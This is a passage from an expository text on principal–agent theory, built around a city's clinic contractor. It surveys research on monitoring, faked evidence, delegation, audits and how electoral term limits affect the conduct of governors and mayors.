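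The city's best remedy is to limit what a contractor may do once its stake is low. In the example, the city could require approval for new ventures, borrowing and payments to owners whenever the stake fell below 33.3. The bank rules described earlier work this way, tightening as capital runs down. With monitoring alone, the city could see the contractor open its cosmetic surgery business but could not stop it. Forgiving part of the bad record would rebuild the stake, but contractors would come to expect forgiveness.

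Some gambles are harder to stop because they almost always succeed. Suppose a contractor saves 3 a year by neglecting its backup generator, and a long power cut happens one year in a hundred. The threat of losing 100 if the generator fails amounts to an average loss of only 1 a year. To deter the neglect through rent, the city would have to pay another 22.2 a year. Promising a reward of 200 to any clinic whose generator works during a long power cut would cost the city only 2 a year on average. A neglectful contractor would then lose 300 in a power cut, counting the missed reward, which is just enough to deter it. Sending someone once a year to start the generator might cost even less.

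### Work that the figures leave out

If the city judges a clinic only by certain figures, neglect of anything else never leads to closure, so q is zero and no stake is large enough to deter it. A larger stake may even do harm, because it gives the contractor more reason to move effort into the work those figures measure.

Suppose a doctor works 40 hours a week, half on blood pressure, which the city measures, and half on depression, which it doesn't. If the benefit of each kind of work rises with the square root of the hours spent on it, an equal split does the most good. The city then announces that it will close clinics with poor blood pressure figures, and she starts working 42 hours, 30 on blood pressure and 12 on depression. The figures improve, but her patients as a group are no better off, since √30 + √12 and √20 + √20 are both about 8.94.

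Holmstrom and Milgrom's (1991) model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. The same reasoning favours a forgiving closure threshold for a clinic's figures when they leave out its most important work. Evidence from schools supports this. Cetemen and Dilmé cite Dinerstein and Opper (2022), who found that giving one performance measure more weight in tenure decisions redirected teachers' effort towards that measure and changed which teachers stayed.

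The direct remedy is to monitor the missing work, for example by having another doctor sit in on consultations. The city could also set a minimum length for appointments about depression, or give that work to a separate contractor whose doctors have no blood pressure figures to improve. These measures limit how the agent may spend its time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also set out to explain bureaucratic constraints and how organisations group tasks into jobs.

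### Evidence that the contractor can fake

Monitoring helps only if the contractor can't cheaply hide its misconduct. Suppose it can hide misconduct completely at a cost of k. The threat of closure then cannot deter any misconduct that brings in more than k, because the contractor can pay k and keep the rest. If slacking saves 10 a year and forging the appointment records costs 4, the contractor gains 6 by doing both. It would lose 111 if the city found out, but this doesn't deter it, because the city won't discover the slacking even if it reads every record.

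Cetemen and Dilmé study a related problem in which an agent is on probation and the principal has to decide whether to hire or fire it. Good agents always work. Bad agents shirk unless they pay a running cost c to imitate good ones. The principal chooses how often its test will produce a pass for an agent that works (the rate λ_G) and a fail for one that shirks (λ_B). Bad agents will not bother to imitate good ones as long as

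λ_G(H − V) + λ_B(V − F) ≤ c

Here H is the agent's payoff if the principal hires it, F is its payoff if the principal fires it, and V is its expected payoff from staying on probation. The left-hand side is what a bad agent gains by imitating a good one, which gives it a chance of passing and removes the risk of failing. If the principal tests any harder than this, bad agents start to imitate good ones and the principal learns nothing from the test. The downside of imitation thus limits how fast the principal can learn.

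Suppose a permanent contract for the clinic is worth 100, closure costs the contractor 50 in lost reputation, and passing for a careful contractor costs a careless one 10 a month. If the city looks for passes and fails at the same rate, the condition becomes λ(H − F) ≤ c, and a verdict can arrive no more than once every 15 months on average. If the permanent contract were worth 250, this would rise to 30 months. A larger stake therefore makes it harder to find out which contractors are careful. In the model, testing is worthwhile only if the cost of imitation exceeds a minimum, which rises in proportion to H − F. Below that minimum, the principal does best to hire or fire immediately and risk a mistake.

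The principal looks for only one kind of evidence at a time, except when its beliefs have settled at a level that a continued lack of evidence does not change. It looks for failures when a bad agent expects little from probation and so has little more to lose, and for passes when the agent expects more. Both policies eventually identify every agent correctly. But when the principal looks only for passes, bad agents stay on probation longer than good ones, which would be a serious drawback in a clinic.

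In the model, work done during probation has no value of its own. That assumption suits an employer who only wants to pick the right person, but patients get better care while a careless contractor behaves well during its trial. When careless contractors imitate careful ones, they undermine the city's attempt to select between them, but the threat of closure still deters poor care while the imitation lasts.

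Evidence that is harder to fake is a better remedy than a larger stake. The city could telephone patients itself or inspect without notice. It could also take record-keeping away from the contractor, which limits what the contractor may do. Falsification is a real risk where careers depend on records. Cetemen and Dilmé cite Jacob and Levitt (2003), who found that pressure for results led to manipulation of standardised test scores.

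### Coming back under a new name

Closure takes little from a contractor that can return the next day as somebody else. "Phoenix companies" do this when the owners of a failed business start the same business again under a new name and leave the old one's debts behind. If the new company can win an equally good contract immediately, the contractor's stake falls from 111 to the cost of registering a company, however high the rent. (An operator that can copy a closed software agent is in much the same position.)

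Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this problem for online communities. In each period, players meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before. If names are permanent, players can sustain full cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous period. But a cheat can escape this punishment by taking a new name if names are free.

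The players could still cooperate by agreeing that a single act of cheating would end cooperation for everybody. But in a large group, somebody will soon press the wrong key and end it by accident. A more robust solution is for newcomers to accept bad treatment from established players. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to a known buyer at once. Anyone who changes names then has to accept the same treatment again.

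The burden falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong. If newcomers replace a tenth of the players each period, the dues use up about 5 percent of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes.

An entry fee would avoid the waste, since somebody receives the money. But a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. A city would face the same problem, because the fee would have to replace the stake that a new name removes. At q = 0.1, the fee for each newcomer would have to be 111 to deter misconduct worth 10.

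Friedman and Resnick prefer to limit each person to one identifier per community. A trusted intermediary would check who a person was and issue this "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, using encryption so that even the intermediary could not link it to the person. Nobody would have to use one, but players would distrust anyone who didn't. Ford and Strauss similarly argue that the trouble comes from disposable identities and seldom from anonymity itself. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each gets one online identity.

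A city has less need to protect anonymity. It could refuse contracts to any company with an owner or manager from a clinic it had closed. It would then have to find out who really controlled each bidder, because a banned owner could put a new company in a relative's name.

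## What does direct monitoring achieve, and what does it damage?

Direct monitoring does most good against misconduct that both sides can recognise in advance, such as staying at home on a working day or billing for imaginary patients. It does more harm when the principal hired the agent to work out what should be done. The agent may then look for fewer ideas and keep some judgements to itself, and the principal still has to pay the inspectors.

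### Ideas that nobody looks for

Suppose the city wants its clinic to start one new programme, such as evening hours or home visits for people with diabetes, but nobody yet knows which of many possible programmes would work. Both the contractor and the city can spend time finding out.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a task of this kind, separating formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A principal with formal authority can always overrule its agent. But a principal that knows nothing about the options does better to approve whatever the agent proposes than to choose for itself, which gives the agent real authority.

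In the model, the agent learns what every project is worth with probability e, and the principal does so with probability E. Each pays more to raise its own chance. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth b to the agent. The agent's favourite is also worth αB to the principal on average, so α measures how closely their interests agree. An informed principal chooses its own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the agent's favourite goes ahead, and if neither is, nothing does. Before research costs, the principal can therefore expect

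EB + (1 − E)eαB

The agent's research changes the outcome only when the principal has learned nothing. The agent therefore stops looking at the point where

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where g′(e) is the cost of raising e a little further. The left-hand side shrinks as E grows, so an agent does less research when its principal is likely to be informed.

As an invented example, suppose the city's favourite programme is worth 10 to the city and the contractor's favourite is worth 9. Given its research costs, the contractor chooses e = 0.8(1 − E).

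| Chance that the city finds out | Chance that the contractor finds out | Chance that any programme goes ahead | Value to the city before its research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 64% | 71% | 6.6 |
| 40% | 48% | 69% | 6.6 |
| 60% | 32% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 80% | 16% | 83% | 8.3 |

A city that does a moderate amount of research is worse off than one that does none, even if the research is free. It does as well as a city that does none only when its own chance of finding out reaches about 61 percent. A city that already knows the subject well should decide for itself. Aghion and Tirole likewise predict that firms will keep control of the activities they know best.

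The city can't get the 7.2 just by promising to stay out. Once the contractor has done its research, the city gains by studying the programmes itself, because the best one is worth 10 and the contractor's proposals are worth 7.2 on average. Aghion and Tirole list several ways to make restraint more believable. A manager who supervises too many contracts has no time to study any closely. The city could require several departments to agree before anyone overrules the contractor, or build a reputation for staying out of small matters. It could also hand over the right to decide, but would then have to accept the contractor's favourite even when it knew of something better.

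Contingent delegation is a compromise in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop it later only with great difficulty. Examples are a president who can be removed only through impeachment and managers who can lose control in a takeover. The principal then intervenes only when the agent's choice would seriously harm the principal's interests. The threat of closure gives a contractor similar protection. Because closing a clinic is expensive, the contractor can expect the city to tolerate small disagreements, so it still has a reason to look for ideas.

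Close control can also stop an agent from sharing what it knows. Suppose the contractor has heard which programmes failed in other cities. Telling the city would make its research easier, and so make the city more likely to choose the programme itself. If the city's favourite gives the contractor only 30 percent of what the contractor's own favourite would, and the contractor has a 60 percent chance of finding that favourite, it does better to say nothing. A contractor with the right to decide doesn't have this reason to stay silent, because in the model it gains from a well-informed city whenever its own research turns up nothing.

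Aghion and Tirole's basic model assumes that the agent doesn't respond to money, so it leaves out one obvious remedy, financial incentives. They also present their examples, mostly of how large companies delegate, as suggestive rather than conclusive.

### Doctors who treat everyone

Watching can also lead an agent to ignore information it already has. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an agent does and seeing what comes of it. The agents in his model are experts who make judgements and want to look able, and the principal can offer them only short contracts with fixed pay. (Holmstrom's result that extra information never hurts the principal assumes that a contract can make use of it.)

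His numerical example can be illustrated with a clinic. Half the doctors are able and half are not, and none of them knows which kind they are. Half the patients with a certain complaint are ill. An able doctor always recognises the illness but can only guess when the patient is healthy. The other doctors guess every time. The right decision is to treat the ill patients and send the healthy ones home.

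If the city sees only whether each decision was right, doctors look most able by being right as often as possible, so they follow their own judgement. They are right five times in eight. The city raises its estimate of the probability that a doctor is able from 50 to 60 percent after a right decision, and lowers it to 33 percent after a wrong one.

Suppose the city also sees whether the doctor treated the patient. If it still expected doctors to follow their judgement, it would conclude the following.

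| The doctor's decision | The patient was | Chance that the doctor is able |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | Ill | 67% |
| Treat | Healthy | 50% |
| Send home | Ill | 0% |
| Send home | Healthy | 50% |

A doctor who treats looks at least as able as one who doesn't, whatever the patient's condition. A doctor who suspects that the patient is healthy would therefore treat anyway. The city can work this out, so treatment stops being evidence of ability. All doctors end up making the same decision for every patient and are right only half the time, and the city learns nothing about which of them are able.

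In Crémer's model, better information weakens the principal's threats, so the agent works less. In Prat's, doctors don't work less when observed, but they disregard their own useful judgements.

The damage depends on how strongly a decision reflects ability. In the example, able doctors suspect illness in half of all healthy patients. If they did so in a quarter or fewer, sending a patient home would be less embarrassing, and doctors would follow their judgement even if the city could see their decisions. The city would then gain from seeing decisions as well as results, because it could identify able doctors more accurately.

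A city that should not read the record of a doctor's decision will find it hard to resist, because after the doctor has decided, reading the record always tells the city something. Prat finds that the city tends to learn most in the cases where it should have committed itself not to read it.

Checking only some decisions avoids the problem. In the example, if the city always learns the result, it can read the record in up to 28 percent of cases, chosen at random, and doctors can still do best by following their judgement. Fear of visible failure keeps doctors from treating everyone, so the limit falls to 15 percent if the city learns the result only half the time. Prat proves that, in general, a principal can look at actions more often when it observes their consequences more reliably.

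The same reasoning favours examining a decision only after its result is known. Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. A city could likewise wait to learn how patients fared before reviewing how their doctors treated them.

Evidence from investment funds is consistent with Prat's argument but doesn't test it directly. Lakonishok and colleagues found in 1992 that American pension funds earned less on shares than mutual funds. Professionals monitor pension funds closely, while mutual funds have many small investors who mostly look at yearly returns. They suggested, as one explanation, that close contact with investors itself caused problems. But the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could affect returns.

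### Cameras, pay and an empty threat

Neither problem arises when both sides know in advance which acts are wrong. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of a taxpayer who cheats and a manager who embezzles, and accept that more checking makes such agents behave better. Most field experiments on monitoring concern acts of this kind.

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever the gain exceeds the expected cost. The no-shirking condition assumes this about the clinic's contractor. The employees raised donations at telephone call centres and could increase their pay by recording pledges that nobody had made. The company telephoned some of the supposed donors to check, and the experiment varied how closely the company appeared to monitor the callers. A significant fraction cheated more when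 monitoring was weaker, as the theory predicts. Many others didn't respond to the change, and how employees responded was related to how fairly they thought the company treated them.

A principal that sets its inspection rate for rational cheaters will therefore spend money watching people who would have behaved anyway. It usually cannot tell in advance who those people are.

A larger experiment was on teacher absence in rural Rajasthan, India, where the charity Seva Mandir ran single-teacher schools. A school closed whenever its teacher stayed away. When researchers visited unannounced in August 2003, 44 percent of teachers were absent. Seva Mandir had relied on occasional visits and reports from village workers, and scolded frequent absentees at meetings every two months.

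Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2011), in *Incentives Work*, compared 57 schools that Seva Mandir chose at random for a new system with 56 other schools. In the 57 schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, using a camera with a tamper-proof clock. A day counted as worked if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers received 500 rupees a month for up to 10 days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the other 56 schools received a flat 1,000 rupees a month and were reminded that they could lose their jobs for poor attendance.

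Over 30 months of random visits, teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in the camera schools and 42 percent in the comparison schools. None of the camera teachers were absent more than half the time, compared with almost a quarter of the comparison teachers. Teachers who had scored lower on an earlier skills test improved more than those who had scored higher, and caught up with them.

Few teachers seem to have cheated the camera system. The photographs agreed with a random visit on the same day in 80 percent of the 1,337 cases that researchers could compare. In 4 percent, the teacher appeared in both photographs but was absent when the visitor came in the middle of the day. More commonly, the visitor found the school open but the photographs did not prove it, often because they were taken less than five hours apart.

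When the school was open, teachers in the two groups were equally likely to be teaching. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory had suggested that monitored teachers might come to school but do less there. After a year, test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher in the camera schools. After two and a half years, pupils in the camera schools were 10 percentage points more likely to have moved on to ordinary primary schools, which required a competency test. Teaching probably takes little extra effort once a teacher has travelled to school. The result might not apply to doctors, who can be in the building all day and still rush their patients.

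The teachers received the camera and the change in pay together, so the experiment alone can't show which of them worked. Ideally, some teachers would have received a camera with no change in pay, but Duflo and colleagues could not arrange this, so they used the pay formula to separate the two effects.

A teacher who has been ill and has worked only 5 of the first 20 working days in a month can't pass 10 days even if she works all the rest, so she will earn 500 rupees whatever she does. The camera still records her absence. When the count restarts the next month, attendance again brings her closer to a bonus. Teachers in her position were more likely to come to school when the new month began. Those who had already passed 10 days, and so already had an incentive to come, showed no such increase.

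Duflo and colleagues then modelled how a teacher decides each day whether to go to work. They fitted the models to data from the camera schools, then set the bonus to zero to predict how often the same teachers would have worked without it. Their preferred model predicted 12.9 days a month, the same as the comparison teachers worked. If being photographed had itself raised attendance, the prediction should have been higher, so daily monitoring seems to have had little or no effect of its own.

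This conclusion depends on the choice of model. The simplest version, which treated all teachers alike, predicted only 1.3 days. The preferred version allowed teachers to differ and absences to come in runs, as they do during an illness. The effect of the pay would be indistinguishable from that of a fear of dismissal that also reset each month and ended at 10 days. Duflo and colleagues think such a fear is unlikely, because Seva Mandir judged teachers over a year or more.

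The models also passed a later test, though not perfectly. In December 2006 Seva Mandir raised the basic pay to 700 rupees for up to 12 days' work and the bonus to 70 rupees a day. The preferred models predicted that teachers would work between 17.8 and 20.2 days a month. Teachers worked 17.4 days, compared with 17.2 before the change.

Seva Mandir dismissed nobody during the evaluation, although about a third of the comparison teachers whom researchers visited at least 20 times were present half the time or less. The charity was well placed to replace them, because teachers had one-year contracts and qualified applicants were waiting for the jobs. The comparison schools therefore show what happens when the principal doesn't carry out a threat of closure, not what a credible threat would have achieved. The charity still needed the cameras, because it had to know who came to work in order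 to pay by the day.

The system lasted, but its advantage shrank. When researchers checked again in 2006 and 2007, attendance was 72 percent in the camera schools and 61 percent in the others, so the gap had fallen from 21 percentage points to 11.

A more recent experiment on Kenyan minibuses also suggests that what the principal does with the data matters. In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) fitted tracking devices to the vehicles and randomly chose which owners could see the information on a mobile app. These owners changed the terms they offered their drivers. The drivers worked harder and took fewer risks with the vehicle, and the owners' profits rose. Driving behaviour, like attendance, is fairly easy for a device to record. A device in a consulting room could time an appointment but could not easily record whether the doctor had listened.

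### Random audits and complaints

A principal can audit a sample of the work instead of paying for constant monitoring. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested government audits on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Auditors normally checked about 4 percent of such projects, but officials in some villages learned beforehand that theirs would certainly be audited. To measure theft, engineers estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's reported spending.

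Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Most of the money that had been going missing still did, so even a guaranteed audit did not make it certain that officials would be punished. Village officials also gave more of the project jobs to their relatives, which suggests they moved to a kind of favour auditors were less likely to question.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring by inviting more of them to meetings where officials accounted for the money and giving some villages anonymous comment forms. On average, this made little difference. It reduced theft from villagers' wages, which each worker had a personal reason to protect, but not theft of building materials, where anyone who complained would bear the trouble alone but share the benefit with the whole village.

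The experiment compared a small chance of an audit with certainty, so it doesn't show what a one-in-five chance would do. Brazil's programme is closer to that case. The federal government there chose municipalities to audit by public lottery, much like the monthly draw a city could use to prove it was keeping up its clinic inspections. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. The 8 percent is a share of existing corruption, so it is a smaller change than the 8 percentage points in Indonesia. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The estimate measures the effect of having been audited, so it leaves out any deterrent effect the lottery had on all municipalities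 from the start.

The other low-effort substitute is to wait for somebody to complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways the US Congress can supervise government agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative to look for problems. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek a remedy, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress seemed to neglect oversight only because observers were looking for patrols, while its members sensibly preferred alarms. Patrols take up time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and alarms leave much of the work and expense to the people who complain.

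Whether complaints raise the chance of detection enough depends on how many people the misconduct harms and whether they notice. Suppose each patient given a rushed appointment has a 2 percent chance of complaining. If the clinic rushes 100 patients, the chance of at least one complaint is 87 percent. If it gives 5 patients the wrong drug, and they are just as likely to complain, the chance is only about 10 percent. When the contractor bills the city for imaginary patients, no patient exists to complain.

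Complaints therefore suit widespread harm that patients can recognise, while fraud against the city needs audits. Patients with dementia, or those who fear losing the only doctor nearby, may also stay silent about serious neglect. The city can help patients spot false claims by sending each of them a record of the treatment it paid for. A patient who never had an X-ray will notice one on the list. Complaints also achieve little unless somebody responds to them. Reports from village workers reached Seva Mandir for years while more than 40 percent of its teachers were absent.

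### Resentment and room to act

Monitoring can also offend people who were behaving well. Psychologists and economists call it crowding-out when an outside control or reward weakens someone's own motivation to do a good job.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested in a laboratory how control affects what an agent gives. The agent had 120 points and could give any number of them to the principal, who received double. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to require a small minimum. Most agents gave less when the principal required a minimum, and when that minimum was low, principals who required it earned less on average than those who did not. If all agents were selfish, requiring a minimum would always have earned the principal more, because they would have given the minimum when required to and nothing otherwise.

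Control in the experiment therefore raised what the least generous agents gave and lowered what the others gave, and the net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose three of a clinic's ten doctors spend 6 minutes with each patient and seven spend 20, for an average of 15.8. The city sets a minimum of 10 minutes, and the three raise their appointments to exactly that. If the other seven resent the rule and cut their appointments to 17 minutes, the average falls to 14.9. If they cut only to 19, the average rises to 16.3.

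Later evidence favours the smaller reaction. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the experiment four times with different groups of students and mostly found that the hidden costs were small. In all these experiments, strangers chose how generous to be in a single session. An employee who has always worked under certain checks may not take them as an insult. Duflo and colleagues had thought incentives might weaken teachers' own motivation, but found no drop in teaching while the schools were open.

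Resentment may matter less than the obstacles that monitors put in an agent's way. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021) ran an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, who buy ordinary supplies for government offices. A separate government accounting office, whose job is to prevent corruption, must approve their purchases. The experiment gave some officers more freedom from this control, some a bonus for good performance, and some both.

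More autonomy alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9 percent, without reducing the quality of what they bought. The effect was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonus had little effect on average, but it helped where the monitor approved purchases promptly. Officers who have to wait months for approval can do little to get a better price, even with a bonus.

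This fits Aghion and Tirole's account, in which interference discourages effort by making it matter less. But the officers bought standard goods whose prices researchers could compare. Autonomy would be riskier for purchases that are hard to value, such as a specialised scanner, because an officer could overpay in return for a bribe and probably go unnoticed. The city could let the clinic's contractor buy gloves and bandages freely and later compare its prices with those of other clinics, but still require approval before it buys the scanner.

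## Does the threat of removal change conduct or only remove bad agents?

The threat of removal both changes conduct and removes bad agents, at least in elections, where the evidence is clearest. American governors who can stand again perform better than governors in the same term who cannot, and governors who have won re-election perform better than newcomers. Elections suit the question because voters can do little to a politician except dismiss her. They can't fine her, suspend her or attend her meetings.

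### A threshold for identical politicians

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models deterrence alone. All politicians in the model have the same abilities and preferences, so voters gain nothing by choosing between them and care only about making the incumbent work.

The governor first sees how favourable conditions are, a number θ between 0 and 1, and then chooses her effort a. Voters see only the result, aθ, and re-elect her if it reaches a threshold K. She has no reason to exceed K, so she either delivers exactly K, which takes effort K/θ, or makes no effort.

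Suppose keeping office is worth 10 to her, in the same units as effort, and voters demand a result of 4. If θ is 0.8, she needs an effort of 5 and makes it. If θ is 0.2, she would need an effort of 20, so she does nothing and loses the election. She gives up whenever θ is below 0.4. If every value of θ is equally likely, the outcomes for other thresholds are as follows.

| Result that voters demand | Chance that the governor delivers it | Average result |
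|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |

The best threshold is half of what office is worth to the governor, so voters can demand more from a governor who has more to lose. Ferejohn concludes from this that voters have less control in a two-party system than they would if many small parties competed. With only two parties, the one that loses office gets it back as soon as the other fails, so it has less to lose.

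The table treats the value of office as fixed, but it depends on what voters will demand later. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also called *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found that Ferejohn overlooked this when he concluded that the threshold should stay constant. If voters will be easier to satisfy next term, keeping office is worth more, so they can demand more now. The best thresholds therefore start high and fall over time. When all conditions are equally likely and an ousted politician cannot return, the chance of re-election starts at 50 percent and rises towards 68 percent.

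Voters in the model can carry out their threat because they lose nothing by replacing the governor. By the time they see a poor result, the harm is done, the replacement is identical, and later politicians will behave the same way whatever the voters do. Voters would also lose nothing by forgiving the governor, so the threat is credible only because they don't mind which politician they get.

Voters also have to agree on what they are judging. If each voter looks only at what she received, the governor needs to satisfy only a bare majority and will choose the voters who ask for least. Those left out do better by asking for less, so demands fall until the governor can do nothing and still win. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the governor by a single figure for the whole population, such as economic growth. A clinic that needed the support of three out of five city departments could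 make them compete to ask for less in the same way.

### Choosing the better politician

Once politicians differ in competence, voters care which one they get. Suppose results average 6 under a competent governor and 4 under an incompetent one, luck spreads the results equally around both averages, and half of all politicians are competent. Voters who are thinking about the next term will apply a threshold of 5, because a governor who delivers more than that is more likely than not to be competent, while a challenger has only an even chance. Even if they announced a threshold of 6 to get more effort, they would still keep a governor who delivered 5.5.

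Fearon saw this difficulty in treating elections as a way to punish poor performance. On election day, voters care about the quality of the next government, and they can no longer change last term's effort. Even a small difference between the candidates can therefore lead voters to abandon the threshold that would have best deterred poor performance. He concluded that it makes more sense to see elections as a way of choosing good politicians. Crémer's city had a similar problem when it discovered that an unlucky contractor was competent.

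Voters who only want to pick the better politician can still make politicians work, because a governor who wants another term has to look competent. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) models both effects. In the model, an incompetent governor always has a bad term. A competent one always has a good term if she makes an effort, and sometimes has one even if she doesn't. Voters re-elect a governor only after a good term.

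Suppose half of all politicians are competent, and a competent governor who makes no effort has a 60 percent chance of a good term. Effort is a small enough burden that a competent governor makes it whenever she can run again.

| Governor | Chance that she is competent | Does she make an effort if competent? | Chance of a good term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term, cannot stand again | 50% | No | 30% |
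| First term, can stand again | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Second term, cannot stand again | 100% | No | 60% |
| Second term, can stand again | 100% | Yes | 100% |

Under a two-term limit, second-term governors do better than first-term ones in this example (60 percent compared with 50), even though they have stopped trying. Comparing only these two groups might therefore suggest that the threat of dismissal had no effect. Measuring deterrence requires comparing governors in the same term who can stand again with those who can't, while measuring the effect of competence requires comparing first-term and second-term governors when neither group can stand again.

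The example also shows how selection can support deterrence. If all politicians were identical, voters would never grant a known last term, and the incentive to work would unravel as it did for a clinic contract with a known last year. Ferejohn avoids this problem by assuming that politicians never reach a known last term. In the example, voters grant a last term because a competent governor who has stopped trying is still expected to perform better than a newcomer who tries. Selection prevents voters from using the threshold they would have preferred, but it makes re-election a believable reward for a good first term.

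### Governors who could not stand again

Some American states limit how many consecutive terms a governor can serve, which makes it possible to test these predictions. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) compared governors between 1950 and 1986 who had reached their limit with those who could run again. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who had reached the limit, an effect that appeared when a Democrat held office. Their working paper found that minimum wages and workers' compensation rules also responded to term limits. These results suggested that the prospect of re-election restrains governors.

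When Besley and Case later extended the data into the mid-1990s, the effect on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared. They suspected that they had left out a variable, which Alt and colleagues thought was competence. In the early years, most governors who could not stand again were serving under a one-term limit, so they had never won re-election. As states moved to two-term limits, a growing share of these governors had won re-election.

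Alt and colleagues tested this idea with data from 1950 to 2000. They studied 14 states that changed from a one-term to a two-term limit between 1965 and 1992, and compared first-term governors who could not stand again with two other groups of governors. They controlled for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and each state's own trend.

| Outcome | First term, can stand again (effect of accountability) | Second term, cannot stand again (effect of competence) |
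|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | 4.8% lower | 4.1% lower |
| State taxes per person | 3.9% lower | 3.0% lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 percentage points lower | 0.07 percentage points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.66 percentage points higher | 0.45 percentage points higher |

All these differences are statistically significant except the effect of competence on growth. The effect of accountability on growth is about a quarter of the average growth rate in these states, which is surprisingly large for a change in governors' incentives alone.

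The two effects are about the same size, which would explain why the earlier result faded. Compared with first-term governors who cannot stand again, first-term governors who can stand again spend 4.8 percent less, and second-term governors who cannot stand again spend 4.1 percent less. Both differences are clear, but a direct comparison of the two lower-spending groups would find a gap of only 0.7 percentage points.

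Low spending is a debatable sign of a governor's effort. Alt and colleagues follow earlier research in using it as a measure of effort, because voters tend to punish governors who raise taxes and spending quickly. But some voters want better schools and are willing to pay for them. Economic growth and borrowing costs are less open to this objection, though a governor has only limited influence over either.

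States also chose when to change their rules, and some may have done so to keep a governor they liked. That would make governors who could stand again look better than if the changes had been made at random. When Alt and colleagues left out whoever was in office at the time of the change, most of the effects grew, including the effect of accountability on growth, which rose to 0.82 percentage points. The change may also have attracted better candidates. New governors had more political experience after it, but the increase was less than two years and could have been due to chance.

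A second comparison, between states with two-term limits and states with none, gives weaker support. Taxes were about 3 percent higher, and state borrowing costs about 0.12 percentage points higher, under second-term governors who could not run again than under those who could. The differences in spending and growth were in the expected direction but too uncertain to be strong evidence.

None of these comparisons shows how much of the competence effect comes from selection, because every second-term governor in the data has both won re-election and had a full term to learn the job. If learning accounts for most of the effect, a principal who dismisses agents often will lose experience each time and may gain little from selection. Alt and colleagues suggest looking for governors who unexpectedly became eligible to run again, for example because a court struck down a term limit.

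The estimates of accountability may be too low, because a governor who can't stand again may still want a seat in the Senate or a good job in business, so she isn't completely free of consequences. The estimates also measure what the threat of losing office adds to the scrutiny that all governors receive from newspapers, legislatures and auditors. It is hard to say what the threat would achieve without that scrutiny.

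A different method gives a broadly similar answer. Aruoba and colleagues fitted a model to governors' approval ratings from 1982 to 2012. As Avis and colleagues report, the possibility of re-election raised the share of first-term governors who made a high effort by 13 percentage points. The share of good governors rose by 8 percentage points between the first and second terms.

The balance between incentives and selection varies in other settings. Alt and colleagues cite Gordon and Huber's study of elected judges, which found that judges sentenced more harshly where they faced partisan, competitive elections, mainly because their incentives differed. But Gagliarducci and Nannicini found that higher pay for Italian mayors improved government mostly by attracting more competent people. Better conduct after a pay rise may therefore come from different agents rather than from a stronger threat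 of removal.

Weakening the threat of removal can make it easier to tell good agents from bad ones. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that a politician with less to gain from re-election is more likely to follow her own preferences in her first term. Voters can then see whether those preferences match theirs, and dismiss her if they don't. In their model, a two-term limit can make voters better off for this reason. Cetemen and Dilmé's model of probation has the same tension between deterring bad conduct and selecting good agents.

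### Mayors and missing money in Brazil

The studies of governors infer effort from taxes and growth. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) measures misconduct more directly. It uses reports from the Brazilian audit lottery described earlier to estimate the share of federal money each town lost to rigged purchasing, diverted funds and inflated bills. Brazil had only recently allowed mayors to run for a second consecutive term, so the audits covered some mayors who could stand again in 2004 and some who couldn't.

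First-term mayors, who could run again, misused 27 percent less federal money than second-term mayors. The average town received about $2 million in federal transfers, and a second-term mayor stole about $55,000 more of it than a first-term mayor did. The estimate compares towns in the same state that auditors examined at the same time, and adjusts for other characteristics of the mayors and towns.

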